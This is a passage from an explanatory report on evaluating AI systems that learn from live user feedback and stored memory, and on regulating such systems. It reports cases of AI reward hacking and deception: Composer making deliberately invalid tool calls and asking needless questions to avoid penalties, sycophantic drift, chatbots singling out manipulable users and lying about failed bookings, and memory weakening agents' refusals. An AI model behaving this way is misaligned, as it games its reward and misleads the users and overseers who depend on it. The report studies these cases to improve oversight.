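| None | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly and for no reason. The A/B test measured the extra hearts accurately, but the researchers found the unnecessary goodbyes by reading replies. The paper's summary describes helpfulness as maintained, which is hard to reconcile with its 16% fall.

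### Cursor's five-hour cycle

By March 2026, Cursor was using live user reactions to train Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the training cycle. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from user interactions, turns the reactions into rewards, updates the model's weights, runs fixed tests and releases the result. The cycle can produce a new version every five hours.

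In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give margins of error or the length of the test. The first two measures resemble the user reactions that Cursor trains on, so they show that training increased what it rewarded. They are weaker evidence that the code improved, because a programmer can keep an edit that contains a bug.

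Composer also found two ways to avoid penalties. One was to deliberately make invalid calls to tools, such as a command for reading files, on tasks it was likely to fail. This worked because Cursor at first discarded training examples that contained invalid calls. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1 and a discarded example scores 0. A real attempt at a task with a 30% chance of success then has an expected reward of −0.4, so an invalid call scores better. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

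Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful, but the reward gave Composer no reason to stop asking, and the share of replies with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

Measures based only on completed edits can improve even as users get fewer successful edits. Suppose Composer makes 90 edits in response to 100 requests, and users keep 72, or 80%. Later it makes only 50 edits in response to another 100 requests, and users keep 45. The share kept has risen to 90%, but the number of successful edits has fallen from 72 to 45.

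When a new version ships every five hours, a bug that takes a month to appear won't show up until about 140 versions later. Bio-creep is also faster, since a loss of 0.05 percentage points per version adds up to 1.7 points in a week. Small mistakes may also have little effect on the reward. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* explains that one bad tool call among hundreds barely changes the final score, so the company trained that later model with a written hint at the point of the mistake.

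### Do real users make reward hacking harder to hide?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, but argue that it also makes the hacking harder to get away with, because real users have work to finish and notice when it isn't done. On a simulated task, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. The GPT-4o update shows that this condition can fail.

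| Fault | Do users notice? | Do they object? | Likely effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that won't run | Yes | Yes | Falls |
| Broken tool call that the company discards | Yes | Yes | None |
| Security hole in working code | Rarely | Only if they find out | None |
| Flattery | Sometimes | Often not | Rises |

Cursor's claim fits the first case well. Its own two examples are less convincing, because the reward favoured both tricks and monitoring revealed the drop in edits. Users did expose GPT-4o's flattery within two days, but they did so through public complaints, after thumbs-up data had helped cause it. Monitoring can also catch tricks in simulated training. According to *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents*, the later model solved one training task by decompiling Java code to reconstruct a missing interface, and Cursor caught this with monitoring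 tools.

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) similarly argues that direct user feedback reduces the risk of reward hacking in a video recommender. In its live test, training on feedback raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on a reward model's predictions. But the feedback signal was based on viewing duration, so a gain in watch time can't show whether the recommender was exploiting that signal.

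### Learning from good and bad lessons

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied how small language models change when they train on their own work every night. Each model tried 30 tasks a day, and a judge chose which attempts the model would train on. The 127 runs lasted from 14 days to a year. In a simulated online shop, models started at about 13 out of 100, and their later average scores depended on the judge.

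| Who chose the lessons | Day 7 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 62 | 63 |
| The model itself | 55 | 27 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user | 45 | 23 |

A one-week trial would have made self-judging look almost as good as knowing the true outcome. In a separate year-long experiment, models that judged themselves after hearing the user ended with an average score of 5.

Kongsilp then used a separate model to judge from users' reactions whether the assistant had succeeded. One version counted polite responses as successes. For example, a shopper who had got nothing thanked the assistant for trying and left, and the failed attempt was used as a training example. Three of the five models trained this way collapsed after the first night. An improved version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, which cut the share of give-ups and polite complaints misclassified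 as successes from 15.8% to 1.0%. Four of the five models trained with this version scored 53 to 60 on day 14, but only 9 to 22 by day 60. Few of their training examples were failed attempts, and Kongsilp doesn't know why they declined.

Interpreting users' reactions more accurately can't help when users don't know the outcome. In simulated customer service, customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking correctly, so they sincerely thanked it for failures. These failures made up 80% of its training examples, and the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%. Even models trained only on true successes got worse overall, perhaps because most of their training examples came from airline tasks.

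Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, models with more failures among their lessons did worse (a correlation of −0.81). This is partly circular, since a collapsed model produces only failures. The first night gives better evidence. Of the seven models that learned that night from a failed attempt a reaction reader had approved, six ended at 3 or below, while only one of the other thirteen ended below 28. Larger models may be less fragile, and these models mostly learned to complete a purchase in the shop.

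A company can also control how widely each piece of feedback applies. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits each message into parts. For example, a user might correct a fact, ask for a comparison with a kitchen, and then request an unrelated poem. The method uses the correction to change the model's default behaviour, uses the request for a comparison to train a second component that suggests refinements only where they seem to fit, and ignores the request for a poem. On a benchmark with simulated feedback, this raised one model's average score from 49.8 to 53.2. When both kinds of feedback changed the default, the score was 51.1.

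Simulated users make such methods look easier than they are. Li and colleagues found fully usable feedback for 97% of tasks in the simulated logs but only about 50% in logs from real users. Gains in users' predicted satisfaction were also modest with the real logs. The method also relies on the original model to identify necessary corrections. If a user confidently "corrects" a right answer and the model doesn't flag the mistake, it will learn the error as a general rule.

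### Checks outside the reward

Evaluators should keep at least one measure of quality out of both the reward and the choice of which version to release. For a coding model, people could review a random sample of accepted edits for bugs. For a chatbot, testers could check for sycophancy by asking the same question twice, asserting the right answer once and a wrong answer once, and seeing whether the model agrees both times.

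Simple counts can reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to test for. A company can track edits per request, clarifying questions, discarded training examples and common closing phrases. These counts would have shown Composer's missing edits and the Meta chatbot's farewells. Reviewers should also read the highest-reward conversations, because successful shortcuts will appear there.

The evaluation should also include delayed outcomes, such as whether anyone has had to repair or remove an edit within a month. With several releases a day, the company can't attribute these outcomes to one version, but it can compare users who get every update with a holdout group on a fixed version. Whether users come back is a poor substitute for these outcomes, because GPT-4o's faulty update did well on that measure too.

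The company can also test its training process with feedback it knows to be wrong. It could train copies of the model on logs in which 0%, 5% or 20% of the reactions are misleading, such as thanks for a failed task, praise for agreeing with a false claim or a complaint about a correct answer. If 5% eliminates the usual improvement, the process needs stricter filtering before it runs on live data. The test should cover many rounds of training, because Kongsilp's self-judging models still showed no obvious problems after a week.

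### Users who are open to manipulation

A model trained on feedback can treat a small group badly while behaving well with everyone else. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users talked about problems such as drug use, and some rated the chatbot highly for encouraging what they wanted to do. Even when only 2% of users rated it this way, the chatbot learned to identify them from clues in the conversation and encourage them, while giving the rest sensible advice.

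Standard tests didn't reveal the difference. When 2% of users were open to manipulation, the chatbot scored the same for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Making safety examples up to 75% of the training data improved the chatbot's scores on such tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. In a booking task, removing conversations that another model judged harmful from the training data stopped the chatbot from lying that a failed booking had succeeded. It learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

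The users and their ratings were simulated, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in real products. But if the group at risk is very small, a random audit sample may contain nobody from it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report an OpenAI analysis that found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of ChatGPT users, or 560,000 people. About three quarters of random samples of 400 users would include none of them, and a sample would need about 4,300 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

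A company can test for targeting by sending the chatbot the same request with different details about the user. One version might describe someone who makes decisions independently, and another someone who depends heavily on the chatbot. If the chatbot warns the first user about drugs but encourages the second to use them, reviewers can see the problem in a single pair of replies. These tests should use the kinds of conversation that supplied the training feedback, because general test questions may not contain the clues the model has learned to recognise. Reviewers should also read extra conversations involving health, money or strong emotional dependence.

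## Evaluating assistants that remember their users

A chat assistant with memory can respond differently to two people who use the same model, because the software saves text about each user between conversations. It may keep old conversations and search them for relevant passages, or have a language model condense them into a profile ("vegetarian, studying for a chemistry exam, dislikes long answers"). Some agents also write instructions to themselves, such as "run the tests before editing". When the user next asks something, the software puts some of this text before the question, which can change the reply without changing the model's weights.

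Because a version includes stored memory, an assistant with a million users has a million versions, and most of them change after every session. A launch test with an empty memory covers only the version that a new user gets on the first day. Memory can also interact badly with other changes. It was one of several things OpenAI changed in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew.

### A paired test

Nobody can test a million versions, but a company can test a sample of them.

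1. Pick users at random, ask for their consent (a memory can hold very private details), and copy each one's full state: memory, profile, settings, prompts and model version. Testing the copy keeps the test questions out of the user's real memory.
2. Write questions for each user on subjects that matter to that person. Some should have known answers, some should assert something false, and some should ask for help that the assistant ought to refuse. A few should need the memory, such as a request for a recipe from someone with an allergy.
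3. Ask every question in a new conversation with the user's own memory, with an empty memory, and with another user's memory. Keep all other instructions the same.
4. Repeat each question several times, because replies vary by chance, and hide the condition from the graders.
5. Compare the results for each user, then average across users.

The third condition is useful only if the questions are personal. If everyone got the same general questions, the "own" and "another user's" conditions would give the same average, because both would test the same set of memories on the same questions.

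Suppose the results look like this.

| | Empty memory | Another user's memory | Own memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions right | 90% | 89% | 88% |
| Agrees with a false claim | 20% | 23% | 31% |
| Refuses a harmful request | 98% | 93% | 93% |
| Suits the user, where memory is needed | 35% | 30% | 85% |

When an assistant has a memory of its user, its agreement with false claims rises by 11 points. A memory of someone else raises agreement by 3 points, so the other 8 depend on the memory being the user's own. Memory also makes the assistant refuse less often, but the drop is the same with either memory. Personal details are therefore probably not the cause of the drop, and editing user profiles wouldn't fix it.

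A test with 100 users and 30 false claims per user yields 3,000 comparisons but covers only 100 memories. If the measured rise varies between users with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error is 1.96 × 20 / √100, or about 4 points. The company should also look at the users with the largest rises, since an average rise of 11 points could mean no change for most users and a very large rise for a few.

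An assistant with no memory would probably score best if the last row of the table were left out. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) has this problem. It tested six language models with and without four memory systems, on 1,700 questions about 20 people. Memory cut the average score by 26% to 61%, but part of the score measures whether the assistant brings up personal details that the question doesn't call for, and an assistant without memory has none to bring up. Resistance to false factual claims is a fairer comparison. On that measure, GPT-4o mini scored 81 out of 100 without memory and 38 to 44 with it.

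Hu and colleagues also measured how well the systems remembered. With GPT-4o mini, the system with the best recall scored 78, against 49 for a simple search of old conversations. But it scored 42 on the test of restraint, where the simple search scored 56. A company that measured only recall would pick the first system without knowing that it did worse on restraint.

### After 1, 10 and 100 sessions, and after a deletion

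A memory grows, so the company should repeat the paired test on the same users after 1, 10 and 100 sessions. Comparing new users with people who have reached 100 sessions would mislead, because most of those who found the assistant annoying have left. If the model has changed between tests, testers can load the saved session-10 memory into the new model. Suppose the assistant agreed with 24% of false claims at session 10 and 31% at session 100, and the new model agrees with 30% when given the session-10 memory. The update then accounts for six points of the seven-point rise, and the 90 extra sessions for one.

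Deletion needs a separate test because traces of a deleted fact can remain. If a user deletes a note about having diabetes, the software may still hold a summary that mentions it, or a later note such as "prefers sugar-free recipes". A company could check for this with two copies of the assistant in the same state. Testers add an invented fact, such as a walnut allergy, to one copy, run both through the same ten sessions, delete the fact, and ask both for cake recipes. If the first copy avoids walnuts more often than the second, the deletion was incomplete. Asking the assistant whether it remembers the allergy isn't enough, since it may say no and still leave out the walnuts.

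### Memory and sycophancy

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested how memories from real use affect sycophancy. For two weeks, 38 US students took their everyday questions to the study's chatbot, sending it 90 messages each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't say or imply that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered without context, with a student's conversations, and with a profile that a language model had written from those conversations.

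| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with conversations (points) | Change with profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The effect is not inevitable, since GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either kind of context. Llama 4 Scout's result is less certain than the others because the model produced gibberish with 38% of the students' conversations, and the researchers left those out.

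Surprisingly, a short profile had more effect than the full conversations it was based on. One likely reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the facts about the user. Unrelated conversations also made three of the models more sycophantic, by 5 to 15 points. Because every student's memory was paired with the same ten conflicts, the study measures the effect of having a memory, not the effect of having the right person's memory.

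The students also rated political explanations from two of the models. Context alone did not significantly change how closely the explanations matched a student's views. When the model could guess those views very accurately, the explanations matched them more closely, by about 0.2 to 0.4 points on a four-point scale.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), working mainly at Meta, separated a user's identity from the conversation history. They tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written for a particular fictional person and designed to get the model to agree. They counted agreement as a fault only when the claim called for correction or doubt.

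| Text placed before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Profile of that person | +7.0 |
| Profile of someone else | Little change |
| Long personal conversation, from that person or another | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| Long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.5 |
| Profile of that person, then the technical conversation | +2.4 |

It matters a great deal whose profile the assistant sees, but much less whose conversation it sees, since even a stranger's personal chat raised agreement. A profile also has less effect when it is further from the message. The right profile added 7.0 points directly before the message but only 3.9 when the long technical conversation came in between (2.4 compared with −1.5).

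All 14 models showed a rise with the right profile, but it ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so a company has to measure its own model. The figures may also overstate the effect in ordinary use, because every message concerned something in that person's profile, while real users often ask about unrelated things.

Unrelated text raised sycophancy in several of the models in the students' study and slightly lowered it in Meta's. One study used general questions and writing tasks as filler, and the other used technical problems. This difference is a good reason to use another user's real memory as the comparison instead of filler.

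### Google DeepMind's five-day trial

Measuring how an assistant's memory changes its users requires an experiment with people, because a paired test only shows how memory changes the assistant's replies. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. In the memory group, the chatbot received summaries of earlier sessions. In the survey group, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire that all participants had filled in beforehand. In the control group, it started afresh every day.

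People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days went by. Their ratings of closeness rose by about 0.18 points per session in the memory group and 0.15 in the control group, or 0.72 and 0.60 points from the first session to the fifth. Most of the rise happens without memory, so a study of the memory group alone would have overstated memory's effect. The remaining 0.12 points have a margin of error of about 0.24, so they could easily be due to chance. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness followed the same pattern.

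Akbulut and colleagues attribute these changes to repeated exposure. The control group rules out personalisation as the main cause, but every group used a chatbot. The study therefore can't separate the effect of repeated chatbot use from the effect of anything else participants did five times, such as answering the same survey questions.

Personalisation did seem to affect a few outcomes. In an exploratory count, the number of personal details people revealed grew by 0.25 per session with memory and 0.16 without. Comfort with asking other people for advice fell in the control and memory groups, but in the survey group, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. The study covered only five days of set topics, so it can't show whether these differences last for months.

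After the first session, the memory group was less inclined than the control group to follow the chatbot's advice, although the chatbot had no memories to use yet. The researchers think the gap may be explained by the memory version's instructions on how to personalise, which the control version lacked. In a paired test, the empty-memory condition should therefore keep those instructions. Comparing it with a fourth condition, in which the whole memory feature is switched off, would measure the effect of the instructions alone.

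### What simulated users can replace

A language model playing the user can complete 100 sessions in hours, while a real user may take months. It can also repeat the same script for every version of the assistant and act out a crisis without putting anyone at risk. Simulated users are therefore suitable for answering questions about the assistant itself, such as whether it refuses less often after 100 sessions or whether a deleted fact reappears.

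Simulated users can't show what happens to a person. A model told to play a lonely student may report growing attached to the assistant, but that is evidence of how the model portrays lonely students. The DeepMind trial could find a rise in closeness only because it studied people. Similarly, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* that finding manipulative language in a reply doesn't show that it influenced anyone's decision. They want researchers to first establish the link between a behaviour and a harm in experiments with people, then use cheap automated tests to look for the behaviour.

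Logs of real conversations are a third option. They show how people behave, and there are enough of them to study rare events. But users choose whether to switch memory on and how much to tell the assistant, so a difference between heavy and light users of memory may have causes other than memory itself.

Simulated users can also be too cooperative. In tests by Li, Pan and colleagues, simulated users gave usable feedback far more often than real users did. Before a company relies on simulated memories at session 100, it can compare them with real ones at session 10. If the real memories raise the assistant's agreement with false claims by 15 points and the simulated ones raise it by 7, the simulation is missing something important about how people talk to the assistant.

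### Agents that write their own lessons

Some agents store lessons from their work instead of facts about a user. They need to be tested on new tasks, because an agent that has only seen a case before can appear to have learned a skill.

Zhang (2026), in *MEDEVOEVAL*, tested an AI doctor that questions simulated patients, orders examinations and gives a diagnosis. After each case, another model scores the result and may write short rules. The software shows the doctor the three most relevant rules before its later decisions. On a series of 500 cases, the doctor got 9.2% of diagnoses exactly right without memory and 13.6% with memory on the first pass through the series. With memory, it got 27.6% on the second pass and 34.2% on the third, but by then its rules came from the same cases it was diagnosing.

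On 200 new cases, the full memory raised accuracy only from 26.0% to 29.5%, with a 95% interval from −3.5 to +10.5 points. Even this may slightly overstate the benefit of the lessons stored beforehand, because the doctor kept adding rules during the test. The clear gains were in efficiency. Consultations took 5.7 turns instead of 6.6, and a combined score for quality and cost rose by 0.048. Shorter consultations account for about 0.018 of that rise, because the score deducts 0.02 per turn.

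Zhang also gave the doctor rules that didn't fit the case, which is equivalent to the test with another user's memory. Over 100 cases, accuracy was 30% with relevant rules and 25% with mismatched ones, a difference that could be due to chance. After correction for multiple tests, the only significant effect of relevant rules was that the doctor ordered 0.28 more examinations per case.

Lessons from harmless work can also weaken an agent's safeguards. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work on ordinary software problems for three rounds and write down its strategies. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. When given the strategies, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Adding a note that the strategies were for reference only raised refusals to 66.9%. The experiment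 did not test unrelated text of the same length, so some of the drop in refusals may be due to the added length.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven models invented work histories in which a shortcut had earned good ratings. One medical agent, whose history showed high ratings for reassuring users, told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. On average, the models acted against the interests of the user or the business in about 72% of the 40 cases, and never did so without the memories. The researchers wrote the histories to make the shortcut tempting, so the result shows that memory can cause this behavior but not how often it does. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

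An assistant's behaviour can change suddenly. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, researchers gave the agent ten test requests after every tenth conversation. Its behaviour was stable until conversation 60, then became much less safe. Shortly before the change, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had inferred that refunds earn good ratings. This was a single simulation with few test requests, but it shows a weakness in testing only after 1, 10 and 100 sessions. That schedule could not have detected the fault until the last test, 40 conversations after it appeared.

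Saving a copy of the memory after every session makes such a fault easier to trace. If the agent passes at session 10 and fails at session 100, testers can test the copy from halfway between, keep halving the range, and find the session responsible in about seven tests, provided the fault persisted once it appeared. The refund rule entered the agent's memory between scheduled tests, so a company can also run a short safety test whenever an agent writes itself a new general rule.

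## Deciding when to release, roll back or re-approve a changed system

A company that finds a fault before release can keep the old version. Once people have used the new version, any damage is harder to undo, so it makes sense to start with a few users and decide in advance what would stop the release.

### Shadow runs and staged release

In a shadow run, the new version processes live cases while users see only the old version's output. For example, a fractions tutor's new marking model could mark every answer for a week while pupils get the old model's marks, so the company finds the new errors before any pupil does. Shadow runs work less well for output that people react to. If the new version would have given a different hint, the company can't see whether the pupil would have understood it. The pupil's next answer and her record also still depend on the question the old version chose,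 even if the new version would have set a different one.

A staged release tests those reactions on a small share of users first. Suppose the tutor runs 100,000 sessions a day, and an update gives a harmful hint in one session in 1,000. Releasing the update to everyone causes about 100 harmful hints on the first day. Releasing it to 1% of users causes about one a day, with a 95% chance of at least one within three days. Noticing one takes longer if people don't read every session. If they read only 100 of the 1,000 sessions each day, they need about a month for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful hint, and by then pupils have received about 30.

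The company should write down its stopping limits before the first stage. One confirmed harmful hint can be enough to stop a release, without a statistical test. A limit on average marking accuracy needs an alarm threshold that allows for repeated checks. Small groups may need a longer stage, because 1% of 100,000 pupils includes only about 50 who are learning English. An unaided test six weeks later comes too late to stop any stage, so a holdout group should stay on the old version until the results arrive.

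### What a rollback leaves behind

OpenAI needed about a day to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o, but restoring a model's weights brings back only part of the earlier system. The old weights then run with records that the newer version wrote, and nobody has tested that combination. A company should rehearse the rollback before release, at least to check that the old software can read the new records.

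Suppose a faulty update makes an AI tutor mark wrong answers as right. The tutor initially estimates a 0.3 probability that a pupil knows how to add fractions. She gets three questions wrong, and Bayesian knowledge tracing raises the estimate to 0.98. The company restores the old weights the next day, but her record still contains 0.98, so the tutor sets her no more fractions. If the company kept her answers, it can mark them again and recalculate the estimate, which comes to 0.11.

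A chat assistant's notes can't be recalculated like this. The company can restore an earlier copy of the memory, but the assistant then loses everything true that it has learned since. The company can instead delete only the notes that the faulty version wrote, but this requires a version label on every note, and later notes may already repeat the mistake.

Unless the company also removes the ratings and answers collected under the faulty version, next month's retraining can bring the fault back. The same data can distort a drift detector with a moving baseline, because the baseline may now include the bad weeks.

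Rolling back the system doesn't undo the habits users formed with the faulty version. Pupils may have learned to press the hint button until the answer appears, and a teacher who found too many wrong marks may have stopped using the tutor. To measure the lasting effect, the company can compare pupils who had the faulty version with a holdout group that never did. If 58% of the first group and 62% of the second pass an unaided test a month after the rollback, the fault is still lowering the pass rate by about four percentage points.

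### A tutor that improves for most pupils but not all

Suppose pupils learning English give 5% of the answers that a tutor marks. The current version marks 88% of their answers correctly and 90% of everyone else's. In a shadow run, a new version marks 84% and 92% correctly. Overall accuracy rises from 89.9% to 91.6%, but accuracy for pupils learning English falls by 4 points, which exceeds the 2-point limit the company had set beforehand for any priority group.

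The run included 600 answers from pupils learning English. Only the old version was right on 6% of them, and only the new version was right on 2%. The new version's accuracy was therefore 4 percentage points lower, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.2 points. The decision depends on the whole interval, from about 1.8 to 6.2 points.

| Change for pupils learning English | If the new version isn't out yet | If it is already live |
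|---|---|---|
| Within the limit (for example, −1 to +1) | Release in stages | Keep it |
| Across the limit (−6.2 to −1.8) | Hold it back from this group and grade more answers | Restore the old version for this group and grade more answers |
| Beyond the limit (for example, −5.4 to −2.6) | Retrain before offering it to this group | Restore the old version for this group and repair its records |

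The tutor is in the second row. If the same error rates held across 1,500 answers, it would move to the third row, and people would need to grade only the 120 or so answers on which the versions disagree.

Giving each group the version that suits it better also produces the fewest errors. Out of 100,000 answers, the old version marks 10,100 wrongly and the new one 8,400, while using both would leave 8,200 wrong. The company then has to maintain two versions and know which pupils are learning English. If it doesn't know, it should keep the old version for everyone, because relaxing the limit after seeing the result would defeat its purpose. Meanwhile, it should repair the new version quickly, because the delay gives other pupils 1,900 more wrong marks in every 100,000 answers.

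### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

Makers of medical devices can't always make these decisions alone. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025) explains that the FDA built its rules for static devices. A significant change to an authorised device normally requires a new marketing submission, in which the company asks for permission to sell the changed version. The company can instead use a predetermined change control plan, under which the FDA reviews certain future changes along with the original device and the company can then make them without asking again.

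The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a presentation for manufacturers, divides the plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes, such as retraining on new data of the same kind or accepting images from another make of scanner.
- The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it against fixed targets and release it. The company has to keep the test data separate from the training data.
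- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, including bias, and the combined effect of all of them.

Each modified version has to be compared with the unmodified device, which helps limit accumulated loss across updates. Similarly, if a competitor seeks FDA clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to one already on sale, it must compare its device with the version from before any changes under the plan.

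In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance with a plan of this kind. The software helps people without specialist training capture ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA's presentation uses an invented device to show the limits of such a plan. The device highlights possible cancers during an imaging examination, and its plan lets the manufacturer make the software faster as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. The manufacturer retrains the software according to the protocol, makes it 20% faster and shows that its performance is statistically equivalent to the original. It can release this version after documenting the change. To market the software for use with a different dose of the imaging drug, it needs a new submission, because the plan doesn't cover that change.

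A planned change also falls outside the plan when the manufacturer departs from the agreed methods or misses the performance targets, according to FDA officials in *Final Guidance* (2025), a presentation transcript. The ordinary rules then apply, and they usually require a new submission. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), plans can cover automatic updates and changes for a single hospital or patient, but every change must stay within the device's intended use. Most changes to the plan itself also need a new submission.

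These plans suit a model that a company retrains for one fixed task, but not a chatbot that learns whatever its users teach it, because nobody could describe the chatbot's changes precisely enough to test them.

### After the FDA's 2025 request for comment

In 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It has since taken several more steps, but none yet requires anyone to monitor a device.

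The most detailed proposals are in the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's summary, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the proposed checks after sale include repeating benchmark tests periodically, having clinicians review samples of output and monitoring for drift. The FDA also asks how a manufacturer should detect changes that another company makes to the underlying model. The paper is not guidance, and RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports on its page *GenAI* that it drew more than 500 comments with competing advice.

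The most important question in *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz points out that the FDA has offered this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. She adds that current quality rules require new checks after a design change, whereas a generative system's performance may drift even when its design stays the same. The trade seems reasonable when failures show up quickly and someone can switch the device off. It is much riskier for a device whose mistakes take years to appear, such as one that misses slow-growing cancers.

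In October, the FDA published its priorities for the next twelve months, which include finalising its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life and drafting guidance on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). On 3 December, ECRI (2026), a non-profit that works on healthcare safety, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. In November, its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work as developing a framework for evaluating devices and said ECRI was looking for hospitals to help, but he gave no timetable (Health Data Management, 2026, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*).

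### EU rules for systems that keep learning

The EU AI Act puts its main duties on high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. The Act also lists systems that evaluate what students have learned in order to steer their learning, so an adaptive tutor used in schools probably counts as high-risk. Three articles matter most for systems that change after sale.

Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. For the tutor, that could mean occasionally testing students on skills it has rated as mastered.

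Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the act's requirements. If a system keeps learning, changes don't count as substantial when the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment. This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan, but outside scrutiny can be weaker. Providers of educational systems carry out the assessment themselves, so no regulator has to approve the planned changes before sale. The act requires providers to describe these changes and their effect on performance in detail, but it doesn't specify how large the changes may be.

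Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system throughout its life, following a written plan, and to collect and analyse performance data, some of which may come from the organisations that use the system. Article 26 requires these organisations, which the act calls deployers, to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it poses a risk, they must inform the provider and suspend its use.

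These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the high-risk list, including those in education, as the National Law Review explains. For AI in products such as medical devices, it postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendments also extend the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This may help companies that don't know which groups their users belong to.

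### What vendors and hospitals can each monitor

Neither a vendor nor a hospital can see everything it would need to judge an AI system.

| | Vendor | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| What changed in the model | Knows, unless another company supplies the model | Depends on the vendor |
| Rare faults | Can combine reports from many hospitals | May see too few cases |
| A fault at one site | May lose it in the average | Can compare its own results over time |
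| Patients' later outcomes | Needs data from hospitals | Holds many of the records |
| Whether staff follow or ignore alerts | Sees only what the software logs | Can observe and ask |

Suppose a fault affects one in 2,000 flagged patients, and each hospital flags 400 patients a month. A single hospital would expect one case every five months, while a vendor with 100 such hospitals would expect 20 cases a month. But the vendor can more easily miss a problem confined to one hospital. If one hospital buys a new scanner and the error rate there doubles from 5% to 10%, the average across all 100 hospitals rises by only 0.05 percentage points.

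The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a reply to the FDA's 2025 request, argues that vendors must be responsible for the continuing integrity of their products because hospitals often can't see inside the models. It calls for vendors to meet standards for performance measures, for thresholds that trigger further evaluation, and for reporting results to users. It adds that some hospitals, particularly rural ones and those that serve poorer patients, may lack the staff to monitor AI, and that many of these hospitals haven't adopted AI.

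Others put more of the burden on hospitals. Alaap Shah, a health lawyer, argues in PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can’t Outsource AI Accountability* (2026) that hospitals can't pass their responsibility to vendors. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the American Medical Association gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate duties.

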